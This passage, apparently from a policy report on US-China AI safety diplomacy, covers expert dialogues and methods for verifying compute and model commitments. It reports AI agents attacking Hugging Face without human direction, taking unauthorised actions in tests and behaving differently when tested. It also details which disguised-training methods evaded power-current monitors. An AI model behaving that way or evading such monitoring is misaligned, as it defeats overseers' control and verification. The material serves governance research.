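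The same government has been more willing to intervene at home. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew them from the market for weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress, American frontier models are subject to a secret licensing system that the government calls voluntary but that is compulsory in practice. Chinese open-weight models are exempt. The administration therefore accepts that governments may need to restrain powerful models, but wants to decide for itself when to do so.

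The secrecy also makes it harder to satisfy China's demand for proof that American companies face the rules Washington wants for others. The Center argues that the United States has mostly met this demand, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That seems too generous, since Beijing cannot judge a framework it has not seen and the audits are more than a year away. Publishing the framework would be an easy way to answer the complaint, and American critics want it published for their own reasons. The demand is also awkward for China, because a sovereignty-first government is asking for evidence about another country's domestic rules before it will discuss shared ones.

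The clearest refusal has been over the pace of AI development. In their open letter, the AI company employees warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Their request to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" means coordinating how quickly companies let AI take over building better AI. This is the proposal most directly aimed at loss of control, but the letter included no mechanism for doing this. OpenAI and Anthropic, which endorsed the letter, had interrupted the training of new models after the July break-ins, but they largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause.

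On 8 September, Bessent said a pause was impossible because China would not join. That is a prediction about Chinese behaviour, so Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation, as the Center for American Progress notes. Washington could test the prediction by asking Beijing what it would accept in return for an equal American limit. Neither September text mentions pacing, so if officials raised the question, they did not announce an answer.

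Xi has appealed for human control of AI but has not publicly offered to slow Chinese development, so his appeals do not show that China would agree to a slowdown. Each government has suspected that a slowdown would help the other. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, and that Beijing thought Amodei's warnings were meant to help the United States. The language has since softened. But the suspicion comes from competition, so two governments with identical views on human rights could feel it just as strongly.

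The division between sovereignty and rights therefore explains only part of the difficulty. The talks between Trump and Xi advanced without any agreement on rights, though this is fairly weak evidence, because Trump's government was not pressing China on rights and the two sides promised each other little. The United States itself often sounds like a sovereignty-first state when deciding whether to accept international rules. In the Shenzhen declaration, it joined China and Russia in calling "the principle of state consent" paramount and warning the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. The EU, the main rights-first power, is much more willing to accept binding rules on AI, and China at least asks for common rules. How much China would accept remains largely untested, because the United States has not yet publicly offered to bind itself to the same terms.

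## What unofficial dialogues between scientists and policy experts have shown

Scientists and policy experts can discuss limits on AI that their governments have not offered each other. Since 2023, prominent Chinese and Western researchers have jointly called for registration of powerful models, outside audits and a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Experts from both sides can evidently describe loss of control in the same words. Their agreement is weaker evidence of what governments would accept, because the organisers tend to invite people who already take the danger seriously, and the participants cannot make commitments on behalf of a state.

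### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened it. The joint statement, published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), has 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. All 19 saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether".

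The signatories wanted governments to require independent audits of frontier developers and registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If an AI system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy, but the signatories did not specify any red lines.

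The group did so at its next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI systems that:

- can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase their own power and influence unduly
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- can carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
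- can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines.

The lines on copying, power and deception describe ways people could lose control of AI, while the one on weapons is about misuse. The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance, and Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed.

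Two months later, China did not join the Seoul ministerial statement, which named self-replication and deception as signs of severe risk. The wording was probably not the reason, since people from Chinese universities, companies and research institutes had just endorsed stricter language in Beijing.

The red lines are hard to apply, as the July 2026 break-ins illustrate. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without human direction, but a regulator would still have had to decide whether stealing some private data amounted to "equivalent harm".

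IDAIS concentrated on institutions at its September 2024 meeting in Venice. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and prepare for emergencies. Before releasing a highly capable model, a developer would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The statement also calls for research into how states could check each other's safety claims.

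Their demand for money had become vaguer. In the archived statement, they ask for safety funds worth "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. In the version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the magazine *Noema*, the funds would eventually reach a third of that spending.

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists began to describe loss of control as a present problem. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), earlier statements had placed the risks mostly in the future, but the Shanghai signatories concluded that some existing AI systems could undermine their creators' attempts to control them and were inclined to do so. They wanted developers to demonstrate safety, governments to agree on verifiable red lines, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse,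 was among the signatories, so the organization is not a neutral observer.

The London meeting of April 2026 turned to the misuse of AI. Its statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026) reproduces in both languages, is almost entirely about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It predicts that within a year, people with very few resources will gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. Loss of control appears only near the end, as one of the "risks ahead".

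The statement probably focuses on misuse because of its timing. Ten days before the meeting, Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos could find unknown flaws in software, and the statement refers to AI that can exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Misuse may also be easier for governments to discuss, since neither Washington nor Beijing has to admit that its own companies might lose control of a model.

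The London demands are less sweeping but more practical than the Oxford ones. The signatories wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They thought delay especially important for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. After two years of mostly voluntary promises from companies, they also wanted a "legal compact" to back these rules. They no longer asked for a fixed share of research budgets.

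### Sovereignty and rights in the statements

The statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London never mention sovereignty or human rights, but they deal with sovereignty indirectly by giving most duties to national regulators.

The Beijing statement calls for an international audit of whether a country's AI rules meet global standards, with access to global markets depending on the result. A sovereignty-first government would find this demand the hardest to accept, because foreigners would be judging its laws, with an economic penalty for failing. Several Chinese academics and executives signed the statement in Beijing, which suggests that they either had considerable freedom or did not expect anyone to act on it.

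Later texts are more cautious. The Venice statement keeps loss of market access as a possible penalty, but accepts that national rules may vary and asks states to recognise each other's rules. In London the signatories asked each leading country to develop its own ability to test models. The English text calls this "domestic capacity", while the official Chinese translation uses *zizhu* (自主), which means "independent" or "self-directed" and fits Beijing's language on sovereignty.

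Rights receive less attention. The London statement recommends identity checks for access to the most dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, with safeguards for users' privacy. A rights-first government could accept this more easily than identity checks for every user. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the Venice statement although it has no rights clause. This is only one signature, but it shows that a prominent defender of human rights can treat loss of control separately from rights. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter from outside the IDAIS series, is broader and lists human rights violations among the dangers.

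Even these narrow texts are ambiguous about values. The English version of the Oxford statement calls for advanced AI to follow its designer's intent and "appropriate norms and values", while the Chinese version has "social norms and values". Neither specifies whose values. A Chinese regulator could cite the sentence to support rules that make chatbots uphold Core Socialist Values, so a treaty borrowing from the statement should leave that sentence out.

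### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has tried to get agreement on research instead of rules. On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to decide which problems in AI safety most needed work. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight drafted a list of topics from the first International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and British and American government bodies. The participants then commented in several rounds, and the writers kept the points that had broad support.

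This method is good at finding common ground but hides disagreement, because readers cannot tell which topics the participants dropped or who objected. Much of the starting material was Western. Two of the eight committee members, Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin, came from Tsinghua, and other participants came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The list of participants included several leading American AI companies but none of their large Chinese competitors.

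That had changed by the second meeting, in May 2026, which drew participants from 13 countries. The revised consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. Two more came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute that advises on policy and standards. The Chinese developers' participation matters because they would have to carry out any testing the two governments agreed on.

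The 2026 edition deals with loss of control in some detail. Its research priorities include:

- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it
- red lines for AI behaviour that undermines human control, clear enough for developers to apply
- ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems
- methods for keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable.

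These problems are the same in Beijing and San Francisco, so researchers can work on them without discussing political systems. A companion report on AI agents compares rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and sets out ten principles for managing agents, including human oversight and the ability to interrupt them.

Both editions argue that rivals can share some safety research without giving up much. They compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange information on aviation safety because a crash harms the whole industry. They suggest sharing, for example, risk thresholds, risk management standards, some evaluations and some methods of checking compliance, but not sensitive intellectual property.

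The comparison with aviation is reasonable for thresholds and standards, but less so for some tests. A crash report teaches a rival aircraft maker little about building a faster plane, whereas a difficult hacking test could help a developer train a model to hack better. Governments could begin with tests for deception and resistance to shutdown, which seem less useful to a competitor, and share the results without the test questions.

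Politics can also enter through the choice of tests. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from CISS, the Tsinghua research centre, Dong suggests that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere could decide together what developers must prove before releasing a system. But Dong calls it naive to expect checking to remove politics, because people still have to decide where the red lines go and where the test data comes from. Both editions of the consensus exclude policy research from their scope, so they do not address who should decide.

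### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and an American visit

Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run a Track II dialogue on AI since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The dialogue therefore continued through the pandemic, the chip controls of 2022 and two changes of US president. Brookings still calls it a dialogue on AI and "national security", while Tsinghua calls it one on AI and "international security".

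The participants have produced three reports on terminology, which led to the CISS glossary, and have recently turned to non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by members of both delegations, Chan recommends common limits on what models may help people do. Otherwise, a terrorist could use whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards. Chan also recommends that the two governments set up emergency lines and exchange information about people who try to misuse AI. If criminals attacked one country and made the other look responsible, officials could use an emergency line to correct the mistake before it started a conflict.

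China's list of people who misuse AI could include dissidents. A rights-first government might therefore want to limit the exchange to attempted cyberattacks and weapons development, and to describe methods without naming people unless there was evidence of a serious crime.

Qi Haotian, of the Chinese delegation, broadly agrees with Chan, provided that cooperation deals with specific dangers, proceeds in small steps and leaves room for development. Qi thinks cooperation on these terms could go ahead "without requiring broader consensus on political values or domestic development models". This is close to the argument for treating loss of control separately from rights, although Qi is writing about misuse.

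The American Michael O'Hanlon is less confident, because laboratories and computers are much harder to monitor than nuclear facilities. He doubts that safety measures will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other, and ends by suggesting that China and Taiwan should find a workable form of coexistence, confederation or commonwealth. Beijing considers Taiwan an internal matter, so an American diplomat who suggested this in talks on AI safety might bring the talks to an end. Scholars can raise it and continue meeting, which is an advantage of unofficial talks. But O'Hanlon's suggestion also shows how easily a discussion of AI can move to the subjects on which the United States and China agree least.

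In April 2026 three Americans went to China specifically to discuss loss of control over AI. Steven Kelly had worked for the FBI and the National Security Council, Mark Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, and Karson Elmgren, a researcher, had worked at OpenAI. They spoke at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum and at a conference in Beijing, and met privately with officials, researchers and company representatives.

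Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, and Elmgren explained how several layers of monitoring could help people oversee complex AI systems. Kelly proposed adapting a method that intelligence agencies use to detect early signs of a crisis, so that governments might notice when control over AI was starting to fail. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote that they had found a basis for structured dialogue.

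Their account is useful evidence that Chinese institutions gave Americans a public platform on this subject, but poor evidence of what Chinese officials think, because it does not name the people the visitors met in private or report what they said. The visitors published it in the week of the presidents' summit and wanted official talks to follow, so they had reason to be encouraging. They did not represent the American government, although two of them had served in it.

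### How much weight the experts' agreement deserves

People who dismiss loss of control over AI as science fiction are unlikely to attend a three-day meeting about it in Venice, or to be invited. The consensus statements also list only the people who signed, not those who attended and refused. They are therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, in China or elsewhere. People closer to policy seem to have other priorities, judging by Matt Sheehan's surveys of Chinese advisers and the UN consultations that Tanner and colleagues describe.

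The statements are also less independent than their number suggests. Bengio and Yao signed all five IDAIS statements and helped lead the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, from which the Singapore organisers drew many of their topics. Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin also appear repeatedly. If this small group is wrong about the danger, most of these documents will be wrong in the same way.

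Gardels describes the IDAIS participants as "disinterested scientists", which is too generous because the Venice signatories included an Anthropic researcher and the chief scientist of Zhipu. Gardels's institute also hosted the meeting. According to IDAIS, the forum that organises the series does not take money from corporate AI laboratories. This removes one source of bias but not the others.

Some of the Chinese participants are close to the state. Fu Ying, who has signed several of the statements, is a former vice foreign minister. In an unofficial copy of IDAIS's website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists two CAICT staff among the Shanghai signatories. In July 2025 an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed publicly that several institutions had founded the China AI Safety and Development Association "with the support of the government".

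A statement by a professor with no government ties shows only what that professor believes, but when staff of a government institute sign a text about AI deceiving its makers, their superiors have probably at least tolerated it. People with such ties can also carry ideas to officials. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and three months later warned in public that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. Zheng has probably mentioned this danger to officials, though the content of the briefing is not public.

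These experts' closeness to the government also makes it harder to know whether they are speaking for themselves. An expert may express concern because the government wants a better reputation abroad. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that Beijing backed the safety association mainly to take part in international discussions. An expert who privately disagreed with the party on AI would also have good reason to keep quiet.

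One example suggests that the setting can influence what experts write. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the first three IDAIS statements, which avoid politics almost completely. He also co-wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, with contributors from state media and government-linked bodies. That report endorses "a community with a shared future for humankind", a favourite phrase of Xi Jinping's, and criticises export controls. Zeng may sincerely believe everything in both the statements and the report, but a reader who saw only the IDAIS statements would underestimate how closely Chinese experts connect AI safety with their government's other complaints.

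Official Chinese documents are better evidence of the experts' influence in China than the statements they sign at conferences. TC260's 2026 framework covers much of the same AI behaviour as the IDAIS statements, but that does not prove the scientists persuaded the officials, who could have read the same industry reports of misbehaving models.

### From unofficial talks to the nuclear statement

Organisers of these meetings often cite the Cold War. Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together from 1957, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties. For AI, the best candidate for a similar success is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

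Unofficial talks are widely thought to have helped prepare that statement, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial, based on the timing and subject of the talks. By the time the two presidents met in Peru, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been discussing AI and security for five years. American and Chinese officials had also held talks on AI in Geneva six months before the presidents met.

In the 2026 collection from Tsinghua, Sun Chenghao of CISS presents the nuclear statement as an agreement between the leaders and does not claim credit for the dialogue, despite having good reason to. Sun describes Track II as a "supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks. To show that the dialogue influenced the statement, historians would need a negotiator's testimony or an unofficial draft whose wording reappears in the official text.

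The United States did not need a joint dialogue to persuade it to agree to the policy in 2024, because it had already made a similar pledge with Britain and France in 2022. If the unofficial talks made a difference, they probably did so in Beijing, where officials may have wondered whether the proposal was a trap. Chinese experts who had discussed the subject with Americans for years could have reassured them. This is plausible, but no public record confirms it.

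It is also hard to tell whether unofficial dialogue influenced the new channel for AI incidents. In July 2025 Concordia AI, CISS, the Carnegie Endowment and others held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Fourteen months later the two governments agreed to set up the channel. The workshop's rules kept participants' remarks anonymous, which helps people speak freely but makes it almost impossible for outsiders to trace an idea from the meeting to a government.

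Experts have since gone further than the 2024 statement. Sun suggests examining nuclear systems step by step to find where AI would be most dangerous, because a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. In July 2026 an assembly that included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and religious leaders issued the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (Arms Control Association, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The declaration calls for a treaty to preserve human control over nuclear launches and opposes letting AI systems improve themselves automatically unless people can monitor and stop them. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents did not take up either idea in their joint declaration that November.

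Experts would find it harder to influence governments on loss of control than on nuclear launch decisions. The nuclear statement required Washington and Beijing to give up very little, because neither wanted a machine to launch its missiles. A government that adopted the Beijing red lines might have to stop its own companies from releasing their best models, or even from training them. Scientists may have helped the two governments announce a policy both already favoured, but they have not yet persuaded either to give up something it wants.

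## Whether commitments can be checked without outside interference

A government that promised to hold back dangerous AI models would have to convince other governments that it was keeping the promise. A promise that doesn't affect its laws, companies or data centres is easy to sign but gives others little reason to trust it. Almost any measure that makes the promise easier to trust also lets outsiders see more of what happens inside the country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) predicts that some governments will resist checks as "an overly intrusive form of governance of their domestic matters".

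Washington and Beijing are suspicious of each other. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who wants proof instead of promises, writes that an unverified pledge does little to reassure Washington. Beijing cannot separate a testing system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests.

Commitments can be hard to check without outside interference. Suppose, for example, that several states, including China and the United States, agree that no developer on their territory may release a model that fails an agreed loss-of-control test. Testers would check whether the model breaks out of isolation, copies itself without permission or resists shutdown. The table lists six levels of compliance checks, from least to most intrusive.

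| Level | What leaves the country | Who decides whether the developer complied | Cheating it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's own report | A statement that the model passed | The reporting state | Releases that the state never reported |
| Incident notices | The time, nature and effects of an escape | The state of origin, though victims may disagree | A false pass, if the model later escapes and somebody notices |
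| Common test methods | Results in an agreed form | The state's own testers, under shared rules | Tests that are too easy or beside the point |
| Joint testing | Results, and limited access to the model | Testers from both sides | Invented results |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | Measurements of power use or data traffic | A joint technical body | Secret training in known data centres |
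| On-site inspection | What inspectors see and may record | Inspectors, then the treaty's members | Tampering with sensors, and hidden sites if inspectors know where to look |

### Reports and incident notices

A state's own report raises almost no sovereignty objection, because nobody outside the government examines anything. The report may still rest on real domestic checks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's frontier AI law, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify the companies' claims. The federal arrangements are looser. According to GCSP, an executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release.

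A foreign government would see only the conclusion. Dong complains that when Americans certify a model as safe, outsiders can hardly tell whether the developer did the assessment itself. An honest report can also be wrong if the company misled its government or the test missed something. The rights objection at this level is that a government might send its findings abroad while hiding them from its own public. A duty to publish the findings would largely answer this objection.

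Other governments can compare incident notices with the report. If State A had reported that a model had passed its tests and the model later attacked a hospital in State B, State B would have good reason to question that result. The US-China incident channel could carry such a notice. But the notice comes after the release, and a government that fears blame or a claim for compensation may describe an escape as an ordinary hack.

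Outsiders sometimes find the problem. Dong recounts that in August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during the institute's own tests. A testing body in one country can evidently publish unwelcome findings about another country's models, at least when the developers are willing to work with it.

### Common methods and joint tests

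Without common methods, a state could approve its models using tests it chose itself. The sovereignty objection is about who writes those methods. Dong argues that American terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" now also serve as tools of industrial policy.

Limited scientific understanding of AI safety also makes commitments hard to check. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) accept that international approval of safety cases, along the lines of the Venice proposal, might be ideal, but find it too hard to discuss at the field's current level of understanding. As a stand-in, they use a limit on the computing power used in training, which is much easier to measure. However, an efficiently trained model could stay under the limit and still resist shutdown.

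Testing a model's behaviour measures the danger more directly but is easier to game. Models may act differently when they recognise a test, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also train its model to answer them well. Some questions therefore have to stay secret until the test begins, and neither government will want the other to be the only one that knows them.

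Joint testing deals with this, but the developer then worries that foreign testers will steal its model, and the testers worry that the developer will keep their questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a partial solution called confidential computing. Both sides review the test program, then run it inside a protected part of a chip, using the developer's model and the testers' questions. Neither side sees the other's material, only the result. The board warns that this protection would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount. It also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

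Cryptographers are working on a method that relies less on trusted hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to trained language models in four steps:

1. The auditor specifies what to measure.
2. The developer commits to one version of the model by handing over a short code that would no longer match if anybody changed the model.
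3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
4. The developer returns the score, with a proof that the committed model produced it.

The texts arrive after the commitment, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. Generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than half a second. These are good results for a research prototype, but the method is not ready for loss-of-control tests, which have to follow an agent through long tasks with real tools. The timings cover only some of the model's operations on short texts, and leading models are many times larger.

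Both sides would also want to know that the model on sale is the one they tested. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a technique in which secure hardware confirms which model produced a given answer, and rates it "near-term". The paper estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service today.

Under joint testing, a foreign tester with a vote on the result could keep a rival's product off the market. The parties could reduce that power by fixing the pass mark in advance and leaving each government to stop its own company from releasing a product that fails. A closed list of tests would address the rights-based objection about political content.

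### Monitoring large computing clusters

Joint tests cover only the models that developers declare. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so monitoring the clusters that house them could reveal an undeclared model. The model would still have to be tested to find out whether it was dangerous.

One method measures the electric current that a chip draws. During training, a program repeatedly updates the model's parameters, and each update leaves a recognisable mark in that current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, the running of finished models and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had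 not encountered.

They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. Software that had not seen the disguise in question caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth hides small updates among ordinary requests, and the software caught between 48% and 88% of those samples, depending on the model. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an update, which raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so cheating would take longer even if it went undetected.

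In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reversed the approach by teaching a monitor to recognise permitted work and flag everything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the method is vulnerable to a contaminated baseline recording. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to 340 samples of supposedly permitted work, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training, with no sign that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the baseline recording closely. Both studies used only one chip, and nobody yet knows how well either method would work across a whole data centre.

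A second method records data traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals practically nothing about the data but no longer matches if anyone alters the data. The inspectors keep the fingerprints and later pick some at random. The operator must then send the original data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the declared work and compare the results without showing the data to the inspectors. About 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported one record in a thousand.

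Repeating the work is feasible in principle. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern software for running AI models gives bit-for-bit identical results if the checker knows certain technical details of the original run. But the traffic device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months. Even a finished device would detect only the results of secret computation leaving the building, not the computation itself, and somebody would have to make sure the building had no other connections.

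Both methods reveal less than an inspector would learn by reading a company's code, but they still reveal some information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that even summary reports from a cluster could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is, especially once an intelligence service combines them with satellite images and hiring data. Better analysis helps inspectors and spies equally, and a government that fears such spying will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access.

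The rights objection to the traffic device is less obvious and may be more serious. The operator must store everything it might later have to produce, including what customers typed, for as long as the agreement requires. Foreign inspectors would not read this data, but local security services might. Limiting the device to clusters that only train models would avoid most of this risk, although Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for traffic with customers.

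Chips could eventually provide evidence of the work they have done, using the same kind of protected area as confidential computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this still needs research, because current versions do not support work spread over many chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts on checks built into hardware, and their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is more optimistic. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some of them with existing hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)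 and also think confident verification is achievable, but they expect cheats to get round chip- and sensor-based methods until research has progressed substantially. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closest to ready. These need no new technology but work badly where employees fear their own government.

Monitoring also works only on clusters that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but might miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, used public sources to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million such chips, though it was looking only for large sites. As developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips, finding hidden sites will probably be the first part of the system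 to fail.

### On-site inspection and the record of arms control

On-site inspectors can count chips, check sensors for tampering and question staff. Arms control offers three main precedents, and China and the United States each have a complicated record with all three.

The oldest such system is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) nuclear safeguards. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a secret weapons programme, which led the agency to seek wider access. A system for AI could fail in the same way if it covered only registered clusters. Permitted and forbidden uses are also harder to separate for AI. Sullivan notes that the line between peaceful nuclear power and weapons is fairly clear, whereas the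 same AI model can be used for both useful research and serious harm.

China and the United States, as recognised nuclear powers, do not have to accept full nuclear safeguards. Each has voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to inspection, so both are used to being inspected largely on terms they choose.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same basic rules to everyone. The Congressional Research Service (2001) called its verification system the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty, because it covers civilian plants as well as government ones. A procedure called managed access makes this tolerable to the host, which may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way.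 At an AI data centre, inspectors might match serial numbers and examine seals without seeing any code.

By April 2022, China had received 593 industrial inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to a China Daily article that also praised the country for firmly safeguarding its sovereignty. Chinese officials evidently see no contradiction between inspections and sovereignty, at least for factories and under fixed rules. But China called for reform of the industry inspection system in a position paper circulated by the OPCW (2025), the organisation that carries out the inspections. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) also objected to efforts to assign blame for chemical attacks when these efforts exceed the convention's mandate.

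The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and then limited inspections on its own territory. The U.S. Code lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending chemical samples abroad for analysis. The treaty's American supporters worried that other countries would copy these exceptions and weaken the system, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). American law also requires a warrant if a company refuses entry, which protects a right that owners in other countries may not have. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

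Biological weapons are the discouraging case. The 1972 convention bans them but contains no verification measures. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. According to the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the United States believed the protocol would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed, although some specialists think they would have failed anyway because of other states' demands.

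Mahley's two complaints could both be correct. Daley explains that a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector could learn a company's secrets and still not know whether it had broken the treaty. AI clusters are easier to see than fermenters, but they also have innocent, commercial and military uses.

China took part in the talks and regretted their failure, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. In October 2025 Shen called a verification mechanism for the convention the most effective way to ensure compliance. China has so far given up little by taking this position, because American opposition meant it never had to admit inspectors under the protocol. When an inspection system for nuclear tests seemed likely in 1996, China pressed for a high voting threshold for approving inspections. Under the resulting treaty, which has never entered into force, an inspection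 would need approval from 30 of the 51 members of the executive council.

Governments must decide how much inspection is enough, because technology will not settle the question for them. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. An AI agreement might likewise cover only what states can check from outside, and miss models that developers train in secret.

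### Consent and pressure

Under the reasoning in the *Wimbledon* case, a state that agrees by treaty to admit inspectors is exercising its sovereignty. Since nobody has coerced the state, the inspection is not interference in the legal sense. The state can set conditions, such as which buildings the inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give and how it can leave the agreement.

Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that an uncooperative party is hiding a violation. That presumption is fair when a government has promised access, but applying it to one that never joined would mean accusing a government of wrongdoing for staying out of a voluntary system.

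Pressure to join is harder to judge. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could replace some country-wide export bans with narrower limits. China might then get more chips in return for accepting monitoring. The offer would probably be lawful, since the Nicaragua judgment held that even a full trade embargo did not break the customary rule against intervention. Beijing could still object that Washington had created the shortage and was now demanding monitoring in return for easing it, which would revive the argument about containment.

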